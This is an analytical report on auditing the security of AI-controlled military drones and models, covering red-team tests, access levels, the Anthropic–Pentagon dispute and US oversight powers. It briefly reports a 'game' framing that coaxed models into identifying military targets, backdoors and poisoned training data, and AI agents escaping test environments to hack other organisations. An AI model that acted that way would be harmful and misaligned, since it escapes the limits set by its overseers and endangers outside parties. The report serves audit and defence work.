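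In August 2019, Synack brought seven hackers to a Las Vegas hotel suite during the DEF CON hacking conference and this time let them handle the device. Over two days, they loaded malicious software onto it, took pliers and screwdrivers to it, and completely dismantled five of the boxes, which cost about $20,000 each. Marks, who visited the suite, reported that they found many flaws, which an attacker could have used to shut the TADS down completely. Hackers had already found some of these flaws in the 2018 test, and the Air Force had tried and failed to fix them.

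The two tests don't isolate the effect of physical access, because the hackers had already studied the device in 2018 and the Pentagon let them be more aggressive in 2019. Nobody has published a count of the 2019 flaws to compare with the 22. Physical access did allow different kinds of attack, though. The hackers could imitate an enemy who had infiltrated the companies that supply the TADS's components, and they could tell the Air Force how the hardware's design made attacks easier. A drone test without physical access would likewise miss what an enemy could do with a captured drone.

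*Hackers Find Serious Vulnerabilities in an F-15 Fighter Jet System* cites an Air Force spokeswoman who said the hackers worked on a device removed from the plane. It is unknown whether the same attacks would work in flight. The TADS collects data and does not aim or fire anything. It may also have been a weak target, since Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, had expected results about this bad. He blamed decades of the Air Force putting cost, schedule and efficiency ahead of security.

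The test still shows how quickly a small group can find serious flaws once it has the hardware. Preparing for such work can take much longer. An organiser of the conference's aviation area, where other hackers attacked scrapped airliner parts and Lego aircraft wired to control systems, told Thomson that the setup and security clearances had meant "eight months of pain".

### Satellites for hackers

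Roper hoped to go further by letting vetted hackers attack every digital system on a military plane at an air base near Las Vegas, and by opening up the ground controls of a working military satellite. He told reporters that he left the F-15 test convinced that the Air Force lacked a kind of expertise the hackers had, according to SatNews' *The Air Force Wants You to Hack Its Satellite in Orbit* (2020).

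The satellite idea became Hack-A-Sat, a series of four contests from 2020 to 2023 in which teams of hackers scored points by solving set challenges. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Hack-A-Sat* describes how the contests became more realistic:

- In 2020, the teams attacked "flatsats", which are working satellite electronics laid out on a bench, and one challenge indirectly involved a satellite in orbit.
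- In 2021, they attacked each other's flatsats while defending their own.
- In 2022, they did the same on a digital copy of a small satellite called Moonlighter.
- For 2023, the Air Force put Moonlighter itself into orbit, and five teams qualified for the final in August.

However, the Air Force had Moonlighter built to be hacked. The laboratory calls it a "hacking sandbox", a place where people can attack freely without doing harm. Breaking into it shows that the hackers are skilled and that a contest can be held safely on hardware in space, but it reveals little about the security of satellites the military depends on. The laboratory's list of achievements includes a community of more than 5,000 security researchers, a training curriculum and new research topics, but not the number of flaws found or fixed.

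A government that wanted to involve outsiders without exposing its weapons could build a drone version of Moonlighter, with the same type of computer as the real one and a vision model trained on harmless pictures. Hackers could find flaws in the software the two drones share, but they would learn nothing about the real drone's model, because its weaknesses depend on its own training data and weights.

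### Language models, doctors and military targets

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and the non-profit Humane Intelligence tested three well-known language models on two medical tasks: summarising doctors' notes and answering questions as a medical adviser. More than 200 participants reported over 800 possible flaws and biases, according to results the Pentagon announced in January 2025. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases'* gives most of the public details.

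The crowdsourced exercise used only internal volunteers, who were clinicians and health analysts from the armed services, the Defense Health Agency and the military's medical university. They made up patients and typed in realistic requests. A Pentagon spokesperson said the findings included demographic bias but would not say much more, and the Pentagon did not name the models. The 800 findings were only "potential" problems, and nobody has published how many were security flaws.

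No weapon was involved, but the same method might work for weapons. A doctor can spot a dangerous omission in a patient summary that a hacker would miss. If a language model summarised intelligence for a drone unit, experienced intelligence officers might notice errors that look harmless to a security specialist. The officers would probably not think of trying prompt injection, so the test would need hackers too.

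Outsiders can test commercial language models without the Pentagon's help. Researchers at the company Vals AI asked such models to identify military targets. About half did so immediately, and almost all complied once the researchers said it was for a game, according to Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*.

Identifying targets on request is a safeguard failure in a civilian product, but a military buyer might want a model that does it. That buyer would care more about whether the model identifies the right targets and whether an enemy can interfere with it, and the model's willingness to answer doesn't show either. A defence ministry might also use a version with different training and instructions from the one on sale, so the results of even a good test of the commercial model may not apply to the military one.

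### AI models that find flaws

The F-15 hackers did their work in 2019, well before AI models became good at finding flaws in software. In June 2026 a US official said that Mythos, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems, some of them within hours. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran the test together, according to *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). It was a red-team exercise, not an outside breach (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

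Senator Mark Warner had already told a Senate hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, attributing this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. The anonymous official claimed less, saying that Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. Without a successful break-in, an identified flaw may still turn out to be harmless or out of an attacker's reach. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The public therefore has one anonymous account and one second-hand account, and neither mentions a weapon.

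An outside team might get much of the benefit without Mythos. More than 100 security experts and company leaders wrote to the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the same Associated Press story. Many of them said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, in security audits. Their letter asked the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's latest models, so they had a reason to play down how special those models were.

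Those restrictions show the risk of relying on one company's model. In June the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all its customers. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. The models came back on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis of the government's new controls on AI models. An audit team that had planned its two weeks with a drone for late June would have lost its main tool. A model that the team can download and run on its own computers avoids this problem and also lets the team keep the weapon's code in the building.

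AI could help most where time is short. In 41 hours, two people can do at most 82 hours of work. Twenty AI agents running throughout would add 820. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, but a team can easily divide the work of searching through code.

AI also makes small flaws more important. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defences, said in September 2026 that attackers can now use AI to chain together flaws that look insignificant one at a time. He added that the number of zero-days, flaws that attackers can use before the software's makers have a fix, had risen tenfold. Twenty minor flaws make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Two people could not try all of those in a short test, but a group of AI agents might. Stanton was talking about networks (*Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*,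 2026), but a drone's planning laptop and update server are ordinary networked computers, so his point probably applies to them too.

A small team would still need people who understand what the agents are doing. Several AI companies have disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. An agent that strayed from a drone's update server into a live military network could do serious damage. Stanton said he would not let anyone release an agent on his network without understanding its actions, because one unexpected change could cut off soldiers during a fight.

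Faster testing would also add to the backlog of repairs. The weapons programme that fixed 1 of its 20 known flaws left 19 unfixed. If AI had helped the testers find 200 flaws and the programme had still fixed only one, 199 would have remained. Developers can use AI to write repairs too, but somebody has to check that each repair doesn't break the weapon.

AI helps less with attacks on the drone's vision model. It might design better patterns, but testers would still have to try them outdoors, and three hundred test flights take about as long as before.

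### Why so little is public about the AI parts

The case for audits depends first on the weapons having flaws that testers can find, and there is good evidence of such flaws in ordinary software. Pentagon teams found serious flaws in nearly every weapon they tested, and outsiders found serious flaws in the F-15 device in two days. AI-controlled weapons use the same kinds of computers, passwords and update links, so there is little reason to expect them to be much safer.

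There are almost no published test results for trained models inside real weapons. The medical exercise tested chatbots, and Vals AI tested commercial products. DARPA's SABER programme is attacking AI on military vehicles but has published no results. The Pentagon may have classified results from other tests. Until such results are published, the evidence that testers can find flaws in a weapon's model comes mostly from experiments with civilian cars and drones.

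The closest public examination of the AI in a fielded weapon comes from Ukrainian investigators who took apart Russian drones used against their country. They didn't need Russia's permission or a contract, and they had unrestricted physical access. But their published findings describe how the drones work rather than how to fool them. If the investigators have found a pattern that makes the drones miss, Ukraine has good reason to keep it secret, because Russia could retrain the model once it found out.

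## How much access an auditor needs

The Ukrainian specialists who took apart Russian drones could read the files on board, but they had no access to training records, an update server or anyone from the manufacturer. An auditor working with a weapon's owner might get all of these, or less than the Ukrainians had. Access affects which flaws an auditor can find and how much confidence is justified when the auditor finds none.

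### Levels of access and assurance

With black-box access, an auditor sees only what goes into a system and what comes out. Grey-box access adds some inside knowledge, such as design documents, an ordinary user's login or the model's confidence scores. White-box access includes the model's weights, its architecture (how its parts connect) and its internal activity while it runs. Documents, training data and staff interviews can accompany any of these but don't always, so a company might hand over the weights and still refuse to let anyone talk to its engineers.

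Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, link access to assurance, meaning how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. They propose four levels for auditing the leading AI companies:

- Limited assurance takes a few weeks. The auditor gets black-box access to several versions of one system and a little internal information, and takes most of the company's statements on trust.
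- Moderate assurance takes months. The auditor gets grey-box access, samples of the training data and logs, and interviews with staff. That is enough to catch carelessness and cherry-picked test results, but not a determined deception.
- High assurance takes years. The auditor gets white-box access to every model, all the training data and the authority to look into anything. Most concealment would come to light, unless someone had tampered with the monitoring equipment or the hardware.
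- Very high assurance assumes that the company is actively trying to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced visits and take sample hardware apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues want this level to be strong enough to verify a treaty.

A January 2026 paper identified only a few audits that reached even limited assurance. It predicted that moderate assurance would become possible within months, but described high assurance as very difficult and very high assurance as infeasible for the time being.

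The levels are a proposal, and nobody has measured how many flaws auditors find at each. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits. The levels are also meant for general-purpose AI. The paper's definition excludes specialised systems such as self-driving cars, so it would also exclude a drone's vision model. The basic reasoning still applies to weapons, because an auditor with little access has to trust the owner, and the owner of a new weapon usually wants it to pass.

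Cost is a bigger obstacle for cheap weapons. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that audits cost $300,000 to $600,000 for limited assurance, $1 million or more for moderate assurance and several million dollars a year for higher levels. If an army bought about 2,200 drones a month, the rate at which Russia reportedly launches Molniya-2s, a $300,000 audit of each month's new version would add about $136 to the price of each drone. That is roughly twice what one Ukrainian company charges for a vision module.

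### What a drone audit needs that a chatbot audit does not

Testing a strike drone in flight is much slower than testing a chatbot, which can answer a typed question within seconds. Fooling an image model by trial and error alone can take thousands of attempts. With one attempt per flight and ten flights a day, 5,000 attempts would take 500 days. If the auditor can put the drone's computer on a bench and feed images straight into it at 30 frames a second, 5,000 attempts take less than three minutes. This is still black-box access, since the auditor doesn't see the model's weights, but it requires the hardware and a way to bypass the camera.

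The auditor needs several drones, because some will crash and others will have to be taken apart. It matters who picks them because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, an audit can be right about the system it examined and wrong about the rest, for instance if the company offered its best-behaved version. At moderate assurance, they want auditors to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use, which for an online chatbot requires statistical inference. With drones, the auditor could choose 20 at random from a depot, read the model file from each one's storage and compare it with the version tested. If one drone in ten carried a different version, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

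The auditor also needs a place to fly the drone, with enough room for it to crash safely and permission to jam signals. Realistic sensor data is harder to get. Public photographs of vehicles are a poor guide to how they look on a cheap camera from a few hundred metres above the smoke and mud of the front, so the auditor needs footage from the drone itself.

To test the update process, an auditor needs the planning laptop, the update server and a working copy of the retraining system, as well as an agreement about what will happen to any data corrupted in the test. DARPA told bidders for SABER that it would test poisoned data pipelines but could not guarantee that the vehicle's operators would retrain on the poisoned images. That is realistic, since an enemy would have no guarantee either. But if the model then behaves normally, the testers may not know whether it resisted the poison or was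 never trained on it. An auditor should ask to trace the poisoned images through a copy of the pipeline, in order to report whether the army's checks stopped them.

### Four flaws at different levels of access

The table below covers four flaws that the example drone might have. Grey-box access here means design documents, a user's login, confidence scores and earlier versions of the model. White-box access adds the source code and the weights. The entries are inferences from how the attacks work, because nobody has published a comparison like this for a weapon. SABER's trials at different levels of access could eventually supply measurements for some entries.

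| Flaw | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | White-box plus training data, records and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak password on the update server | Can find a default or common password by trying it. Cannot rule out a weak one on an unknown account. | Can try every documented account, but may miss undocumented ones. | Can also find passwords in the source code. May miss bad ones that operators chose later. | Can learn whether staff share passwords and whether anyone fixed earlier findings. |
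| Adversarial input | Can prove that a pattern works. A failed search shows little. | Can improve a pattern step by step by watching the confidence scores. | Can compute strong patterns directly, but must still try them outdoors. | Can see which scenes are rare in the training data and test those first. |
| Poisoned training data | Can notice strange errors, but cannot tell poison from poor training. | Can work out which version the errors first appeared in. | Can look for unusual internal activity, usually without finding its cause. | Can search for altered images and trace who supplied them. May miss subtle changes. |
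| Backdoor | Can find one only by luck or a good guess. | Can compare versions, which helps only if one of them is clean. | Can search the model for likely triggers. Finding none proves little. | Can find the images that planted it, unless someone altered the weights directly. |

Extra access helps an auditor least in finding the password, which a competent hacker may well find from outside. An owner who grants only black-box access can therefore still get a useful audit of the ordinary software. Black-box testing is close to useless for finding poisoned data and backdoors, and access to the weights alone doesn't solve the problem.

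The most useful evidence about those two flaws may be a log of who supplied each batch of images and who could change the weights. If the owner never kept such a log, no level of access will provide it, but the auditor can report its absence as a flaw in its own right.

### Starting with nothing or with everything

GAO's interviewees disagreed about whether testers should start with inside information. Part of the difficulty is that they wanted one test to both measure how long a break-in takes and find flaws inside the system. Suppose a team has ten working days and would need six to break into the update server without help. That leaves four days to examine everything behind the login. If the owner provides the password at the start, the team can spend all ten days looking for flaws, but nobody learns how long a break-in takes.

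SABER's red team starts without a ready-made way in, so it has to gain access as part of each attack. It might hack a sensor to corrupt its images, for example, or place a printed pattern in the scene. This makes a failed attack hard to interpret, because the vision model may have resisted the pattern or the team may never have got it in front of the camera. Trials with white-box access help to separate these explanations.

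Giving testers the model's weights at the start can be more realistic than giving them nothing, because an enemy that recovered an unencrypted drone could get the weights from it. The update server stays at home, so an enemy would have to attack it from outside. A sensible audit could give the team full information about the drone on the first day and none about the server.

The team could still run both kinds of test on the server. The testers would have, say, three days to break in on their own, and then the owner would give them a login whether or not they had succeeded. Penetration testers often work this way. The order matters because people cannot forget what they have seen. *AI Integrity* proposes starting with full access and removing it in later rounds, which would require new testers for those rounds.

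### Who holds the code, the weights and the data

An army that wants an audit may not be able to grant all this access itself. It has the drones, the battlefield footage and the mission files, but the manufacturer may hold the source code and the weights, a subcontractor may run the update server, and another company may make the onboard computer.

Under US defence procurement rules, the Pentagon's rights to software depend largely on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for everything, it can generally use and share the code as it likes. If the contractor paid, the government's rights are much narrower, and for commercial software it usually gets the same kind of licence as other customers. An independent audit would require the Pentagon to give the code to an outside firm, but with some exceptions it cannot do this with a contractor's restricted code. Even broad rights are of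 little use if the contract didn't require the contractor to deliver a copy. The rules were written for code and technical drawings and don't clearly cover model weights and training data, so a careful buyer would name these in the contract.

*When Deft Hands Are Needed*, in Business Law Today, describes the Pentagon's strategy for acquiring rights in AI systems as conflicted and raises the concern that the Pentagon needs contractors' permission to modify and upgrade military AI. Without sufficient rights, the military might also be unable to show an auditor the code or fix the problems the auditor found.

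The contractor, by contrast, may know how it trained the model but not where the army flies the drone or what the drone's cameras record there. Its engineers can't easily reproduce a failure if the army won't release the footage. Ukraine's ministry has been unusually open, giving drone companies access to its labelled battlefield frames.

Brundage and colleagues suggest secure rooms, monitored computers and agreements with penalties for leaks. They also want to prevent the company from watching the tests, so that it can't train its model to pass them. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip, might let a contractor's model run on an army's footage without the contractor seeing the footage or the army seeing the model's weights. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this for evaluations, but only on small systems that were not in real use.

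Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can, when a company refuses access without a good reason. Drawing such a conclusion is harder with weapons, because the law may forbid the contractor to show the material. The auditor can still state which conclusions it can't reach without that material.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

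Sometimes the buyer worries about the supplier's influence over a model. The Pentagon had used a government version of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, since March 2025. The terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and in March Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

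A Pentagon memo argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain backdoors.

Anthropic replied that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what military users type. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and a new version has to replace the old one completely. Before approving a version, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it with realistic prompts and compare its answers with those of people and earlier baselines. Nobody rebutted this evidence, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal court's ruling on one of the two designations.

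In that case the Pentagon then argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument on 27 August. The Pentagon had not explained in its record why its own tests would miss such an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The remaining reason was that officials didn't trust the company, and Lin found that they had unlawfully punished it for criticising the government. In the other case, the government was still arguing in May that Anthropic might "pull the plug at any time", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

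The federal appeals court in Washington heard that other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), and upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law in Lin's case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the broader law the appeals court applied covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. The majority relied on influence that Anthropic openly exercises by training restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A disagreement over a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when it was needed.

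Judges Katsas and Rao, in the majority, ruled against Anthropic without needing to find a kill switch. They reasoned that the Pentagon would have to keep taking new versions, each shaped by Anthropic's training, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). They accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that motive was legally irrelevant. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears beside words like "sabotage" and so requires deliberate subversion and deception, which an openly stated restriction does not involve. She warned that any replacement supplier would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels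 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) argued in November that the court probably would.

Before the ruling, the appeals court had asked whether Anthropic can affect its models "before or after" delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The published evidence suggests that it can do so before delivery but not after. An audit of each new version is therefore the natural safeguard, and the access it needs depends on which risk it is meant to detect. Black-box tests can find many trained-in restrictions, because testers can give Claude the military's tasks and count the refusals, but they are poor at finding a trigger that a supplier has deliberately hidden.

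The Pentagon has a valid technical concern about poisoned updates, though it never made the case in its record. The concern applies to every company that sells it a language model, so excluding one leaves the risk from the others. White-box access to all of their models, along with the training records, would reduce that risk more than excluding one company. The Pentagon may prefer suppliers it trusts, but its trust doesn't show what is in their models. The appeals court accepted Hegseth's "clean break" in place of a slow and costly inquiry into each possible use of Claude.

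### Copies, simulators and designs

An owner who won't lend auditors the real weapon can offer a substitute. DARPA told bidders for its SABER programme that they might get a surrogate vehicle to practise on before the trials, but that they should be ready to use their own.

The closest substitute for a drone is a ground copy, which has the same computer, software and model weights but sits on a bench. Testers can attack its passwords and updates, search the model for backdoors and feed it thousands of images without risking a crash. But they miss the effects of outdoor conditions such as glare, vibration and weak radio signals. If they bypass the camera, they also miss attacks on it, such as one that used sound to make a drone follow a different object. A ground copy also won't show tampering done to other drones in the factory or depot, and its settings may drift from the fleet's.

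A simulator models both the drone and its surroundings. If it runs a million flights without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.0003%, but only for simulated conditions. If the programmers left out the way wet roads reflect light, no number of simulated flights will reveal that reflections cause the drone's AI model to make errors. Many simulators also replace the drone's software with a simplified version, so tests may miss a weak password or an unsigned update. Simulators are most useful for choosing which situations to test in the few real flights.

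An unclassified twin would be a drone with a harmless model in place of the real one, built for hackers to attack like Moonlighter, the Air Force's satellite for hackers. Researchers without security clearances could test it, but they would miss any poisoned data or backdoor in the real model. An adversarial pattern that fools the twin might fool the real drone, but in the *FlyTrap* experiments only one pattern also worked on products with unknown software. The owner would have to check every finding on the real weapon, so someone would still need access to it.

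Testing can also start before the drone is built. At the design stage, an auditor reads the plans and asks how an enemy would attack each part. This could reveal that the drone will accept unsigned updates, or that one stolen login would give an attacker access to the whole fleet. It will miss later mistakes, such as a technician forgetting to change a default password, and it can't reveal anything about the model's weights, because nobody has trained the model yet. But flaws are easy to fix at this stage. For example, the army can require signed updates by adding a sentence to the contract before signing it.

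## Who has the legal power to demand an audit

An army can hire an auditor for its own drone, but another body needs a mandate to audit the drone without the army's consent. A mandate is a legal power or duty to test that the weapon's owner cannot simply refuse. Several American bodies hold part of such a mandate, but the one with the strongest powers recently lost most of its staff.

### The operational test office

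Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests, according to a letter to the Pentagon from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The President appoints the office's Director with the Senate's consent, and must give Congress the reasons for removing the Director.

Section 139 of title 10 of the US Code gives the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation access to all Pentagon records and data that the Director considers necessary. The Director can also send observers to any operational test and take a concern to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. For a drone audit, that access would cover the Pentagon's own footage, logs and test reports, but not source code or model weights that the manufacturer never delivered.

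Section 4171 gives the Director some control over timing. In a major weapons programme, operational testing cannot start until the Director has approved the plan in writing. The Pentagon cannot begin full production until the testing is complete and the Director has reported to the Secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Director could refuse a plan that left out attacks on the drone's update server, and the programme would have to wait until the plan included them.

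But the Director cannot veto the weapon. Once the report has arrived, the Pentagon may buy the drone even if the report concludes that it attacks decoys half the time. The Pentagon can also send early copies into combat before testing ends, though the Director then has to report sooner. A bad report still goes to the committees that approve the money.

Section 4171 also limits the manufacturer's influence on the test. The manufacturer's employees may do only the jobs they would do when troops use the weapon in combat, such as maintenance. The Director generally cannot hire advisers who helped develop the weapon.

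These protections apply automatically only to programmes whose planned purchases exceed a threshold in the billions of dollars. An army that bought 2,200 drones a month for five years at an assumed $5,000 each would spend $660 million, which is below that threshold. The Director can add smaller programmes to the office's oversight list but doesn't have to, so whether the office examines a cheap AI-controlled drone depends largely on the Director's priorities and staff.

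### How the office lost most of its staff

On 27 May 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and drop any work that was redundant or that no statute required. He said an internal review had found that this non-essential work made it harder to deliver weapons quickly, and he expected to save $300 million a year. The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, although 20 of the 126 were vacant, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

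The armed services have their own test organisations, so some duplication is plausible. But lawmakers complained in August 2026 that the Pentagon had given them no analysis to justify the cuts.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The office's evaluators told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. These evaluators have an interest in winning back their colleagues' jobs, but the number of programmes per authorised civilian post did rise, from about two to almost six. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, but the number of posts fell faster.

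The cuts don't fully explain why the number of programmes fell. Staff told GAO that some programmes left the list because the Pentagon cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed its oversight.

The office has since regained some posts. A breakdown by GAO adds up to 45 civilian posts in January 2026. The cyber assessment group, which matters most for a security audit, went from ten posts to five and then back to nine. The group for land warfare went from 19 to four and had recovered only to five. If the army owned the drone, the office might have people who understand hacking but few who know how soldiers use the weapon. (The breakdown covers only 89 of the 126 posts that existed before the order, so the recovery is hard to measure exactly.)

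Fast-track programmes are the largest gap in oversight. By February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 were on the oversight list, even though Congress had provided money in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. GAO reported that evaluators worried the armed services could choose the fast track to avoid testing, but it did not report that any service had done so. Hegseth's instruction to drop non-statutory work makes the gap harder to close, because no statute explicitly requires the office to oversee fast-track or classified programmes. GAO suggested that Congress consider adding such a requirement.

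Congress pushed back with Section 904 of the 2026 defence act, which requires the Pentagon to request enough money each year for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. The Pentagon's next request still proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of the armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the staff cuts and restore the office's annual reports, which had disappeared from its website.

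Hegseth could remove most of the staff who read the records, even though he could not repeal the Director's right to see them. Any new law that relied on the office to audit AI-controlled weapons would have the same weakness unless Congress also protected its staff and funding.

### The 2015 order to look for cyber flaws

Congress once ordered something close to a security audit of every major weapon. Section 1647 of the 2016 defence act, which became law in November 2015, required the Secretary of Defense to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of each major weapon system by the end of 2019. Congress later told the Pentagon to set rules for reassessing weapons as the weapons and the threats to them changed.

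The manager of a weapons programme couldn't refuse such an evaluation, but the Secretary could exempt a weapon by certifying to Congress that all its known vulnerabilities had minimal consequences. An untested weapon would have few known vulnerabilities, so the weapons most in need of an evaluation could be the easiest to exempt.

The Secretary also chose the testers and decided what they could see. Congress received updates, but no finding, however serious, would have kept a weapon out of service. The order covered only major systems, so a cheap drone would again have fallen outside it.

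### GAO and the inspector general

GAO has a legal right to Pentagon records and can examine many records of the Pentagon's contractors. If the Pentagon refuses to hand over a record, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can sue, with exceptions for matters such as foreign intelligence. GAO could use this right to read a red team's report on the example drone. But the right covers records, and doesn't clearly allow GAO to test the drone's security by attacking it.

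GAO answers to Congress, which makes it more independent of the Pentagon than any other body with regular access to weapons records. But it cannot stop a weapon or force the Pentagon to fix one. A December 2025 GAO report on weapons testing made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon had addressed none of them by August 2026, according to Senator Warren's office.

The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department, reports to both the Secretary and Congress, and can read the department's records and subpoena documents from contractors. But the Secretary may block an audit that requires access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence, or other information whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. A list of ways to misdirect a strike drone could easily qualify. If the Secretary blocks an audit, the inspector general must tell Congress.

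Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

### Directive 3000.09

Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, senior officials can stop a weapon, which the test office cannot do. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, must approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, any of these officials can ask the Deputy Secretary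 to waive the requirements in case of "urgent military need".

Many AI-controlled weapons need no such review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, so a drone with last-mile targeting does not need one as long as a pilot picks each target. It also exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles. Maven would presumably be exempt too, since a person orders each strike. But an American version of the V2U without a modem would need approval.

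The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, also covers weapons that change after approval. It requires a new review if a modified weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. It is unclear how this applies to routine retraining. If every weekly version of a drone's model counted as substantially different, senior officials would have to approve 52 new versions a year, twice each. But if no weekly version counted, small changes could add up to a model very different from the one they approved. A sensible rule might require a new review whenever the model's results on a fixed set of tests changed by more than an agreed amount.

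The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons has two weaknesses as a power to demand an audit. The officials involved all work for the Secretary of Defense, and the Secretary can change the review because it is Pentagon policy. The public also has little way of knowing how the review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson, asked about the reviews, refused to discuss any particular weapon.

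The directive may already be changing. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered Hegseth to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid revision could put troops and allies at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or restricted commanders' judgement over the use of force. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). No revised version appears to be public. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of any change, so lawmakers should learn of a revision even if it isn't published.

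The bodies with some power over American weapons compare as follows:

| Who | What they may see | Whether they can stop a weapon | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test office | Pentagon records and operational tests | Can delay full production of a major weapon | The Secretary and Congress |
| Teams under section 1647 | Whatever the Secretary lets them see | No | The Secretary |
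| GAO | Pentagon records and many contractor records | No | Congress |
| Pentagon inspector general | Pentagon records and subpoenaed documents, unless the Secretary blocks the audit | No | The Secretary and Congress |
| Reviewers under Directive 3000.09 | Whatever the Pentagon gives them for the review | Yes, unless the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver | The Secretary |

The officials who can stop a weapon all work for the Secretary, while the body most independent of the Secretary can only read records and make recommendations.

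### The 2026 defence act

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set policy for the Pentagon. Most federal AI legislation enacted since the release of ChatGPT has been part of one of these acts, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). The 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, contains nearly two dozen AI provisions.

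Section 1513 is the most useful provision for security audits. It requires the Pentagon to work with industry and academia on a framework of security standards for AI systems, covering insider threats, data poisoning and adversarial tampering. The Pentagon must then apply the resulting practices to AI contractors, through its procurement rules or something similar. This could give auditors the binding standard they lack and add cybersecurity requirements to weapons contracts like those GAO found had none.

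However, the Pentagon must weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect it to favour speed, because Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 memo that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Contractors would also have to follow the standards, but nobody would necessarily test whether their weapons resist attack.

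Section 1533 requires a team led by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to write a standard method for assessing AI models, including their security, by June 2027. The Pentagon must then assess all its major AI systems by January 2028. If a drone's makers retrained its model every week, it would go through more than 100 versions between the act's passage and the January 2028 deadline.

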